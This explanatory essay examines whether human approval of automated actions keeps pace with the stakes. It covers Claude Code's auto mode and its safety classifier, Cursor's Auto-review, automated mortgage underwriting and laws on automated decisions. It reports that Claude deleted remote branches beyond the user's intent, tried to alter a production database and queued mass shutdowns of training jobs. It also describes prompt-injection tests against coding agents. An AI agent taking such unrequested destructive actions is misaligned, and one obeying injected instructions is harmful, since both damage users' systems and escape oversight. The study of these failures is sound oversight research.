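The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

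The study has several other weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer prompts. The setting was artificial, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose company's database was in danger. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

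Real mistakes can also be harder to recognise than the commands in the study. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Some of the 52 were found only because an employee had refused them, so people who pay attention do catch real mistakes.

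Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and if they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed as well as the classifier.

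These problems make the exact gap uncertain, but it is large. The testers would have had to refuse more than six times as many commands to match the classifier.

### When a prompt is worth answering

The review threshold, L* = c / (p × d), helps explain why developers turned off approval prompts. Suppose a programmer's time costs $90 an hour and each prompt takes 10 seconds to answer, so a check costs 25 cents (c), and that one command in 10,000 is dangerous (p). A careful programmer might catch 80% of the dangerous commands (d), and an inattentive one might catch 13.6%, as the testers did.

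When a classifier already checks commands, adding a person catches fewer extra mistakes. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, or 0.6% of the total. A careful programmer who caught 80% of the classifier's misses would add about 9%.

| Who checks the command | Dangerous commands caught by the person alone | Loss above which the person's check pays |
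|---|---|---|
| A careful programmer | 80% | About $3,100 |
| An inattentive programmer | 13.6% | About $18,400 |
| A careful programmer, after the classifier | 9% more than the classifier | About $28,400 |
| An inattentive programmer, after the classifier | 0.6% more than the classifier | About $440,000 |

On these assumptions, few everyday commands justify a prompt once a classifier is in place. A change to a live payment system might, but only if the programmer reads the prompt. A careful check would probably take longer than 10 seconds, which would raise the thresholds in the first and third rows.

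Prompts also hold up the agent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic adds that auto mode users at business customers submit about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. Developers can still review the finished code. At Adobe, for example, agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers review the results.

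### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan, and customers who used Claude through its API or another company's cloud, still had to opt in. Anthropic wanted to give these customers' administrators time to review the change, and planned to make auto mode their default within about a month.

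In September, these customers' sessions still started in Manual mode. By mid-October, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan and cloud service. Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

Auto mode, the new default, reduces the approvals people give and also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had described such questions as an important kind of oversight.

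Other companies have made similar changes. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made a classifier called Auto-review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* explains that Cursor instructed the classifier to be lenient when the security stakes are low and more cautious when they are high. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can often find a safer alternative, so the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

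Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested how often instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could trick it into doing harm. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 5.83% of attempts in Auto-review mode and 19.03% in Full Access mode. None succeeded against Claude in auto mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which might perform differently.

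Cursor's classifier follows the optimists' principle that riskier actions deserve closer checks, but software does most of the checking. With tools like this, total oversight can increase with the stakes even while human oversight declines. That is reassuring only if the classifier rarely fails on the actions that matter most, and a 7% or 17% miss rate could allow serious accidents. The 7% comes from the safety company Apollo Research's simulated attacks, which were more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes.

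### Were larger buyers more careful?

Enterprise customers kept manual approval as their default for up to two months longer than individuals did, but Anthropic set that timetable, so the delay doesn't show that buyers with more at stake were more careful. An Enterprise plan is also a poor measure of stakes, since a large advertising agency might have one while a small firm that writes software for hospitals might use a Team plan. It would be more informative to know how many administrators turned auto mode on before they had to decide, and how many turned it off afterwards.

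The known examples are mixed. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees before Anthropic made it the default for anyone. By contrast, Gomes and McPeak mention that at some enterprise customers working with Cursor, about 40% of agents' actions had previously been blocked. Those companies may have been cautious, or their rules may have been too crude to tell harmless actions from dangerous ones.

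One remaining exception depends on the kind of work. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law that protects patients' health information, still start in Manual mode, though their users can switch to auto. Banks and power companies have no such exception unless their administrators create one. The stricter default therefore follows a legal category, even though a mistake at a power company could do far more harm than many mistakes with patient data.

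The best evidence of caution comes from individual engineers. Vorwerck describes three who use auto mode for most of their work but keep some actions for themselves:

- Kai Zhou, at the self-driving technology company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.
- Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, doesn't let it approve messages to other people.
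- Chad Kunsman, at the business software company Gusto, checks each action by hand when Claude is working on production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on.

Kunsman weighs the time he saves against the mistakes Claude could reasonably make and "how catastrophic that would be." He nearly describes the review threshold, and he presents it as his own judgement rather than a rule he has to follow. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they may not be typical, but it had little reason to exaggerate how often people avoid automatic approval in an article meant to sell it.

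Zhou's experience also supports the sceptics. Before auto mode existed, he built his own tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers hated constant prompts, but skipping permissions was too dangerous for the company to allow. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out, even though auto mode leaves most decisions about sensitive actions to a classifier.

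Gusto adopted auto mode partly because approval prompts had been pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Auto mode's classifier adds a check for engineers who would otherwise use bypass mode, but those who read every prompt carefully lose one. Anthropic makes the same distinction and says that auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it changed the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

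Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes examples of this danger. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning separate versions of a project's code. Claude deleted branches from the remote copy of the project, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In another, Claude tried to change how a production database was organised. Anthropic attributes both mistakes to Claude taking more initiative than the user intended. It doesn't report how much damage followed or which permission mode was on, so it's unclear whether a prompt would have helped.

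Auto mode's classifier has prevented at least one larger accident. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer who had already approved dozens of harmless commands in that session might have approved these too.

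Under the new default, developers who want to follow Anthropic's advice have to recognise a high-stakes change in advance and switch modes. Their employer can make this more reliable with rules that require human approval for particular actions, even in auto mode. The number of employers with such rules would be a good measure of whether buyers want more human oversight at higher stakes, but Anthropic has published figures only for rules that let commands through.

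## How mortgage and consumer credit decisions were handed to machines

Coding agents are only a few years old, and developers can undo many of their mistakes. Mortgage lending has a longer history of automation and higher stakes, since a lender can lose tens of thousands of dollars on a bad loan and a family can lose its home. In the early 1990s, people still made most mortgage decisions in the United States. By 2023, lenders were using software from the companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to assess around two thirds of new mortgages, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025).

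Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders (Duke University, 2021). A lender that sells a loan can lend the money again, so most lenders try to make loans that one of the two companies will buy.

### From rules of thumb to statistics

An underwriter decides whether a loan is safe enough to make. Before 1990, underwriters applied one fixed limit to the loan as a share of the house's value and another to the borrower's monthly payments as a share of income, as Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019) describe in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. If an application exceeded a limit, the underwriter had to judge whether, say, a large down payment made up for a low income. Few underwriters had seen enough defaults to judge this well, because most borrowers repay.

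Lenders first tried to make computers imitate underwriters. In 1993, the mortgage lender Countrywide introduced a system whose designers had watched experts at work and turned their decisions into rules. Systems like this were fast and consistent, but their designers had copied the underwriters' reasoning without checking whether it was sound, and by 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted the systems' accuracy.

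Freddie Mac studied which past borrowers had stopped paying. It found that people with credit scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as people with scores above 660. The share of income that went to payments predicted little, although underwriters had taken it very seriously.

At first, Freddie Mac used credit scores to guide how closely people reviewed each borrower. In July 1995, it advised lenders to give a basic review to borrowers who scored above 660, a more comprehensive one to those between 620 and 660, and the most detailed one to those below 620. Optimists would expect a careful buyer to do this. But the same year, Freddie Mac released software that could approve a loan without any such review.

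### An application's path through the software

Freddie Mac's system was called Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's was Desktop Underwriter. The lender entered facts about the borrower, the property and the loan, and the software combined them into a risk assessment. In 2000, Freddie Mac disclosed that its model used 14 factors, the most important being the borrower's equity in the house, the type of loan and credit scores.

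If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution", a human underwriter had to review the application before Freddie Mac would consider buying the loan. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter worked in a similar way but mostly applied Fannie Mae's existing manual rules. Around 1997, Fannie Mae adopted statistical rules like Freddie Mac's.

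Freddie Mac gave underwriters a one-page worksheet that shows how a statistical model weighs one fact against another. A loan passed if it had 15 risk units or fewer. One borrower got 30 units because her debt payments took more than half of her income, but her credit score above 790 removed 16, so she passed with 14. Another borrower's debt payments took less than a third of his income, but he failed because his credit score of 640 added 17 units. An underwriter who relied on the traditional limit for debt payments, 36% of income, might have decided both cases the other way.

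Once Freddie Mac buys a loan, it takes on most of the risk that the borrower will stop paying, sometimes sharing that risk with a mortgage insurer. However, it can make the lender buy the loan back if the lender didn't follow its guidelines. The lender therefore has a strong reason to verify the borrower's stated income, but much less reason to question the software's assessment.

### Freddie Mac's test of its underwriters

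Freddie Mac had an unusual chance to compare underwriters with a statistical model. It had bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender under a programme for lower-income borrowers, and its inspectors then reported that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of the loans with the model's worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000.

Both methods rated about half of the loans good enough to buy, but they often disagreed about which ones. Loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure in their first three years almost three times as often as loans that passed. Foote and colleagues quote the economist John Straka, who wrote that the underwriters' ratings performed "not much better (if better) than flipping coins." The loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they approved.

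Gates, Perry and Zorn later assessed the same loans with reconstructed versions of Loan Prospector. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) gives the results for each group of loans. Readers can use these to calculate how many bad loans, those on which the borrower fell at least 90 days behind, each method would have caught.

| Who assessed the loans | Share of all loans rejected | Share of bad loans caught |
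|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 48% | 47% |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 55% | 91% |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 13% | 39% |

The underwriters did no better than chance, since rejecting 48% of the loans at random would also catch about 48% of the bad ones. The 2000 version caught fewer bad loans than the underwriters, but it rejected only about a quarter as many overall.

These results show that the review threshold is incomplete, because it counts the mistakes a reviewer catches (*d*) but not the good actions the reviewer blocks. The underwriters' *d* of 47% overstates how useful they were, since they also rejected almost half of the good loans. The same would be true of a supervisor at the online shop who refused every second refund.

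The test has weaknesses. Freddie Mac designed the software, employed Gates and her co-authors, and wanted lenders to trust its product. The original lender's staff had already approved every loan, so the test doesn't show how well people screen out the worst applicants. The designers of the 2000 version may have learned from defaults in the period the test covered. Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector before three years of results were available, so the test can't have prompted the launch, though it may have strengthened the company's confidence afterwards.

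As that confidence grew, Freddie Mac let the software approve more loans. The 1995 version would have accepted 45% of the loans in the test, and borrowers in that group fell behind about a fifth as often as average. The 2000 version would have accepted 87%, and borrowers in that larger group fell behind 70% as often as average. Freddie Mac had used much of the gain in accuracy to approve more borrowers without human review, including some it would once have considered too risky. Sceptics expect the same to happen with AI agents.

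### Why lenders adopted it

Lenders adopted the software more slowly than Freddie Mac might have hoped. In early 1997, they used the two companies' systems for less than a quarter of eligible loans. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in November 1995, and one lender complained that, after fees, the system didn't seem to save any money.

Lenders changed their minds because of the number of applications. When interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993, so many homeowners applied to refinance that approved loans took an average of two months to close. Lenders had to find more underwriters quickly or make customers wait, and both raised *c*, the cost of each review. When refinancing boomed again in 1998, lenders could use the software, and their use of it rose sharply, to just over 60% of eligible loans by 2001. Fannie Mae later claimed that automation had cut the cost of making a loan by as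 much as $1,500.

The software itself saved borrowers only a few days. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early adopters with similar lenders and found that the time from application to closing fell by 3.6 days with Loan Prospector and 3.0 days with Desktop Underwriter. Foote and colleagues report that refinancing took about ten fewer business days after 1995, but their figure includes the effects of other changes. Even if software assesses a loan in minutes, the borrower still has to wait for the rest of the process.

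The rules for selling loans added a different pressure. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan explain that lenders could sell certain loans only if the buyer's software had approved them. Loan Prospector sometimes accepted borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72% of their income, twice the traditional limit. A lender that insisted on manual underwriting might have had to turn these borrowers away while a rival approved them and sold the loans. This resembles the competition that sceptics describe, except that two powerful companies set the terms.

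Concern about racial discrimination was another reason to rely less on human judgement. Gates and colleagues say that research on lending in the early 1990s led to calls for more objective decisions. Software didn't end the concern, since a model can repeat inequalities in its data. In more recent lending, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds a racial gap of one to two percentage points in refusals after accounting for applicants' observable risk. It attributes at least some of this gap to risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe directly.

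### What people still decided

Some lenders ran every application through the software and had underwriters review only those it didn't accept. Human oversight therefore rose with risk, but it depended mainly on the chance of default, not on how much harm a default would do. The reviews were also slow. In data from 2018 and 2019, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that loans the software hadn't recommended for approval took about six days longer to close.

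Loan Prospector could approve an ordinary loan by itself, but a "caution" rating left the decision to a person, which in principle protected applicants from refusal by a machine. Yet after lenders adopted the system, early users took 11 fewer days to refuse applicants than before, relative to similar lenders. Underwriters may have had more time for difficult cases, or they may have treated "caution" as a reason to refuse.

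People also handled cases where the software lacked data, but these became less common. Until 2017, lenders had to manually underwrite borrowers who had no credit scores. Freddie Mac (2017) then began to automate these assessments for borrowers who could show other payment records, such as rent paid on time.

### A randomised test in car loans

The usual reason for sending unusual cases to a person is that people handle them better. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, tested this with car loans, using an experiment that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. Differences in the results were therefore unlikely to come from differences in the borrowers. An earlier version of the paper reports a sample of 140,000 applications.

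The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider where underwriters had more opportunity to put other interests ahead of the lender's. A lender that sent only its hardest cases to underwriters would therefore be giving them the loans they handled worst.

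Some loans were still outstanding when the researchers measured the results, so they used a statistical model to predict the remaining defaults. The algorithm also set higher interest rates, which helped the lender's profits but didn't necessarily benefit borrowers. Indarte (2021), a finance researcher who commented on the paper at a conference, questioned what caused the gap and whether it would appear elsewhere.

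However, an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014) describes loan officers who added value even though the lender had an automated model with more than 700 facts about each borrower. People can evidently have useful information that a model lacks, but a lender has to measure their decisions to find out whether they do.

Online mortgage lenders offer weaker evidence about human review. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster and colleagues) found that these lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others, without higher defaults, as their market share grew from 2% to 8% between 2010 and 2016. But Johnson and Tzur-Ilan point out that most of the other lenders probably used automated underwriting too, so the comparison is mainly between online and traditional applications.

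### Loans without human intervention

Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports one of the highest rates of automation. It announced in February 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with "no human intervention by Upstart" (Upstart, 2026).

That figure covers loans, not applications, so it doesn't show how often a person reviews a refusal. It also doesn't show whether a bank's own staff intervene. Most importantly, it combines personal, car and home loans, so it doesn't show whether larger loans get more human review. If Upstart automated 95% of small personal loans and 40% of home loans, the total could still exceed 90%, as long as home loans were a small share of the business.

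Home loans are becoming a larger part of Upstart's lending. Its *2025 Annual Report* says that car and home lending each grew fivefold in a year. In the last quarter, 11 outside partners supplied 70% of the money for these loans. They presumably carry much of the risk, so they have a direct interest in whether the models work, even if they never look at an individual application.

### What the 2008 crisis shows

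Foote and colleagues do not think the American housing crash shows that lenders trusted software too much. They find that automated underwriting made it easier to borrow a lot on a low current income in the 1990s, but that mortgages in the 2000s boom grew at a similar rate across all income levels. They think this pattern fits widespread optimism about house prices better than looser rules. An earlier version of their paper (2018) adds that the technology may still have helped the boom grow by making it easier for borrowers and lenders to act on that optimism.

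Johnson and Tzur-Ilan give the software a larger role. They argue that it increased borrowing at every income level, so similar growth across incomes doesn't rule it out as a cause. House prices rose faster in areas where more lenders had adopted Loan Prospector early. Extending this result to the whole country, they estimate that automated underwriting raised prices by 16% between 1993 and 2005. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that later adopters had the same effect as early ones. The paper's first version, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, attributed more than half of the growth in house prices between 1993 and 2002 to the software, a claim that the revised abstract omits.

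Many of the most notorious loans came from subprime lenders, which charged riskier borrowers higher rates and at first had little interest in Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems. HUD, the American housing department, reports that one panel speaker blamed the crisis on irresponsible subprime products and said many of the borrowers could have managed a traditional mortgage. If so, an underwriter who examined each borrower more carefully would have missed the main problem, which was the loan itself.

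The crisis also reveals a limit of Freddie Mac's test. A model can rank borrowers correctly and still greatly underestimate total losses. Suppose it predicts that 1% of one group and 4% of another will default, and a fall in house prices triples both rates. The second group is still four times as risky as the first, but the lender loses three times as much as it planned for. When thousands of lenders use the same model, they make this mistake together. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in different counties moved more closely together when their lenders shared an underwriting system, and they warn that this could add to the risk to the financial system.

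After the crash, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made lenders buy back more of the loans that broke their rules. Lenders followed the rules more carefully, and refinancing slowed. Losses made lenders more cautious, as optimists would expect, but they responded by documenting loans properly and kept using the software.

### How far the precedent applies to agents

Freddie Mac, which stood to lose a great deal from bad loans, led the move away from human approval. The potential losses gave it a reason to measure whether underwriters or software judged loans better, and the underwriters did badly. For sceptics, this is a strong precedent because it suggests that a buyer will keep human approval of large decisions only until it has evidence that software makes fewer mistakes.

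Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Freddie Mac kept control. It inspected loans after buying them, made lenders take back faulty ones and sent uncertain cases to people. They prefer these kinds of control to having people approve every action. The precedent counts against the idea that requirements for human approval will last, but not against their broader view that businesses will keep AI under control.

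An underwriting model is also much easier to validate than an agent. It makes one kind of prediction from a fixed set of facts, and lenders can check each prediction against how the loan performed within a few years. Freddie Mac could draw on the records of millions of mortgages. The software couldn't email a borrower, move money or change its own instructions. Freddie Mac followed its loans for three years, and a company may replace the model behind an agent several times in that period, so a long record of outcomes would describe an agent that no longer exists.

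The shop's refunds are fairly similar to loans, since there are many of them and the shop can eventually find out which were wrong. Changes to suppliers' bank details are rare, and a single mistake could be very expensive. If buyers wait for the kind of evidence Freddie Mac had, human approval should last much longer for bank details than for large refunds. But they may not wait, judging by coding tools, where Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users less than five months after introducing it.

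## Where the law requires a human decision

To tell how much caution buyers choose for themselves, one has to know what the law would make them do anyway. People use "human oversight" for three quite different legal duties:

- **Approval:** a person must make or accept each decision before it takes effect.
- **Intervention:** the system may act alone, but someone must be able to watch it, override it and stop it.
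- **Appeal:** the system may act alone, and a person looks at the case only if the individual affected asks.

Most statutes on automated decisions require human intervention or a chance to appeal, so a buyer who has a person approve every decision is usually doing more than the law requires. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications a month and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take about 167 hours of staff time a month, while reviewing only the appeals would take five hours if 3% of refused applicants appealed.

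### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Using an agent to pay a shop's suppliers is not on the list, however large the payments.

The official text of the oversight rule appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

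- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

These requirements cover only abilities, so a lender could meet all of them without an employee looking at a particular application before the software refuses it.

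Article 14 requires human approval only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, notes that this is the only place where the Act specifies how many people must provide oversight. But the requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in that work can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception covers some of the most harmful mistakes.

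Article 14 also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the law demands the increase in oversight that the optimists predict. Under Article 26, as summarised in Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the buyer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between supplier and buyer asymmetric. A supplier can display a warning to overseers not to trust the system too much, but the buyer decides whether each overseer gets 20 cases a day or 400.

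Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated the amendment from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect in time. The amendment also clarified the scope of a grace period for some existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

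The delay helps to show whether firms use human oversight because they want it or because the law requires it. Articles 14 and 26 did not yet require it of European lenders and employers in 2026, although some firms were probably preparing for the original date. If those firms keep their overseers through the extra 16 months, that will be some evidence that they want them.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

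Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company may still leave such a decision to software if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore either involve a human in every refusal or rely on an exception and offer an appeal.

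LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British public services, points out that data protection law may require human review, and that human review also determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. This gives a lender a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, since that person's presence might take the whole system outside the rule on solely automated decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

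The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling relied on the German court's finding, and that it had been unclear whether a score could be a decision at all.

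Whether the ruling applies therefore depends on how a lender behaves rather than on its written procedures. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and another refuses 60 because its staff weigh other evidence. The ruling clearly covers scores sold to the first bank and may not cover those sold to the second, though the judges set no cutoff percentage. They also didn't ask whether bank staff caught mistakes, so a bank whose officers overruled the score at random might look better under this test than one whose officers agreed with it for good reasons.

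The CJEU held that this kind of scoring is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, with its safeguards. The law therefore doesn't simply require a person to approve each loan.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A lender no longer needs an exception to refuse a loan automatically, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them make their case, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

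These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Under draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a meaningful reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the outcome, and the review must happen before the decision reaches the person. Spot checks aren't enough, because if a lender's staff review 100 of 1,000 refusals, the other 900 are still solely automated.

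Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens before anyone applies. But the ICO distinguishes systems that evaluate people from those that apply a simple rule a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. On this reasoning, software that rejects applicants under 18 may only be carrying out a person's decision, but software that rejects applicants it rates as risky makes the decision itself.

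The government can change what counts as meaningful involvement by regulation, without a new Act. The ICO is also preparing a code of practice that courts will have to take into account, though it probably won't take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so they would not count if an officer had that opportunity but never used it. As with the EU's exception for police and border work, the legal requirement is looser in a field where mistakes can be very serious.

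### American law

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is one of the few statutes that actually require a person to approve a decision. Health insurers may use software to process requests for treatment, and the software can approve treatment by itself, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona passed a similar law in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally.

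Federal law does not require a human to make credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them, whether an employee or a model made the decision.

Some states have tried to add a right of appeal. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, let people appeal an automated loan refusal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026. Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a similar right in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, arguing that it would discourage investment.

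### One refused loan

Suppose an online lender's software refuses a woman's loan application at two in the morning, when no staff are working.

| Where she lives | Must a person act before the refusal? | Must a person act afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Only if no exception applies | Yes, if she asks |
| UK | No, unless the software used sensitive data and no exception applies | Yes, if she asks |
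| US, under federal credit law | No | No, but the lender must give its reasons or tell her how to get them |

If the European lender relied heavily on an agency's score, the agency would need an exception too. From December 2027, the lender will also need trained staff who can override the software, subject to the grace period for existing systems.

The lender could instead hold the refusal until nine o'clock and have an employee consider it properly. In Britain, the special safeguards for automated decisions would no longer apply. In the EU, the lender's own decision would no longer be solely automated, though the agency's score might still count as a solely automated decision. The law therefore gives the lender some reason to add a reviewer, but doesn't require one.

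### Would buyers keep people involved anyway?

These laws may mostly require what careful buyers already wanted. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of its draft guidance, cites a British government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. Not all of this AI makes automated decisions about people, as the assessment notes, so much of the checking probably happens where Article 22 never applied.

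Article 22 also does not cover the most dangerous action on the online shop's list, changing a corporate supplier's bank details, because it protects individuals. If the shop keeps that action away from its agent, it does so for its own reasons. The British financial firms that rarely planned to let agents initiate payments may also have had their own reasons, although financial supervisors do press banks to control their models.

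Hiring supports the opposite reading, that the law requires more caution than buyers exercise on their own. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence the regulator gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes that many were "likely" rejecting or selecting candidates without meaningful human involvement, and with fewer safeguards than the law required. These employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator, so others may well have been less careful. However, the ICO describes its work with them as voluntary engagement, not an audit.

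Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions, according to *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson. This casts doubt on the 84% figure, because these employers might sincerely have told a survey that people checked the results.

It also shows that a law alone is not enough. Article 22 had applied since 2018, but many employers still left such decisions to software. They changed their behaviour because a regulator questioned them. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations.

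The difference between payments and hiring probably comes from who a mistake harms. A firm that pays a thief loses its own money. When software wrongly rejects a candidate, the employer usually hires someone else and never finds out about the mistake. In its assessment, the ICO calls this a market failure, since individuals often suffer the consequences when automated decisions go wrong.

Suppose a lender uses software to decide loan applications. Each human check costs the lender $15, 5% of the software's decisions are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of those. The review threshold is then 15 / (0.05 × 0.5), or $600, and checking saves the lender money only if a mistake would cost it more than that. A bad loan might cost it $8,000, so it has good reason to check approvals. Wrongly refusing a customer might cost it $400 in lost profit, so it has no financial reason to check refusals, even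 if the customer ends up paying $2,000 more in interest elsewhere. California's SB 1120 requires a human for insurance denials, which an insurer has the least financial reason to check because they save it money.

Lobbying is harder to interpret. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* says that British business had lobbied on automated decision-making for some time, often without realising that the old law allowed it, with human oversight in some circumstances. Companies would have had less reason to lobby against Article 22 if it had only required what they already did. But they may have objected to the paperwork or the uncertainty rather than to the reviewers. Chambers also doesn't say which businesses lobbied, and a company that sells automation has different interests from one that bears the consequences of its mistakes.

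The EU's delay is similarly ambiguous. It relieved companies of a duty, but the Commission had argued for more time partly because the technical standards companies would follow weren't ready.

Uncertainty about the law can also keep people in charge. In figures quoted by the ICO, 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI. A lender that puts off buying an automated system because its lawyers are unsure will keep using human underwriters, and it will look cautious in a survey until the lawyers are satisfied. One purpose of the new British guidance is to reduce such doubts.

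The loosening of British law offers a better test than any of this, because lenders have been freer to automate refusals since February 2026, while the harm a refusal does has stayed the same. If they keep reviewing refusals before sending them, they probably wanted to. If the reviews gradually stop, Article 22 was a bigger reason for them than the lenders' own caution. The comparison would have to count only reviews of refusals, since lenders have their own reasons for checking approvals.

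### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic objects that approving every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* notes that this is also an argument against laws that would require such approval.

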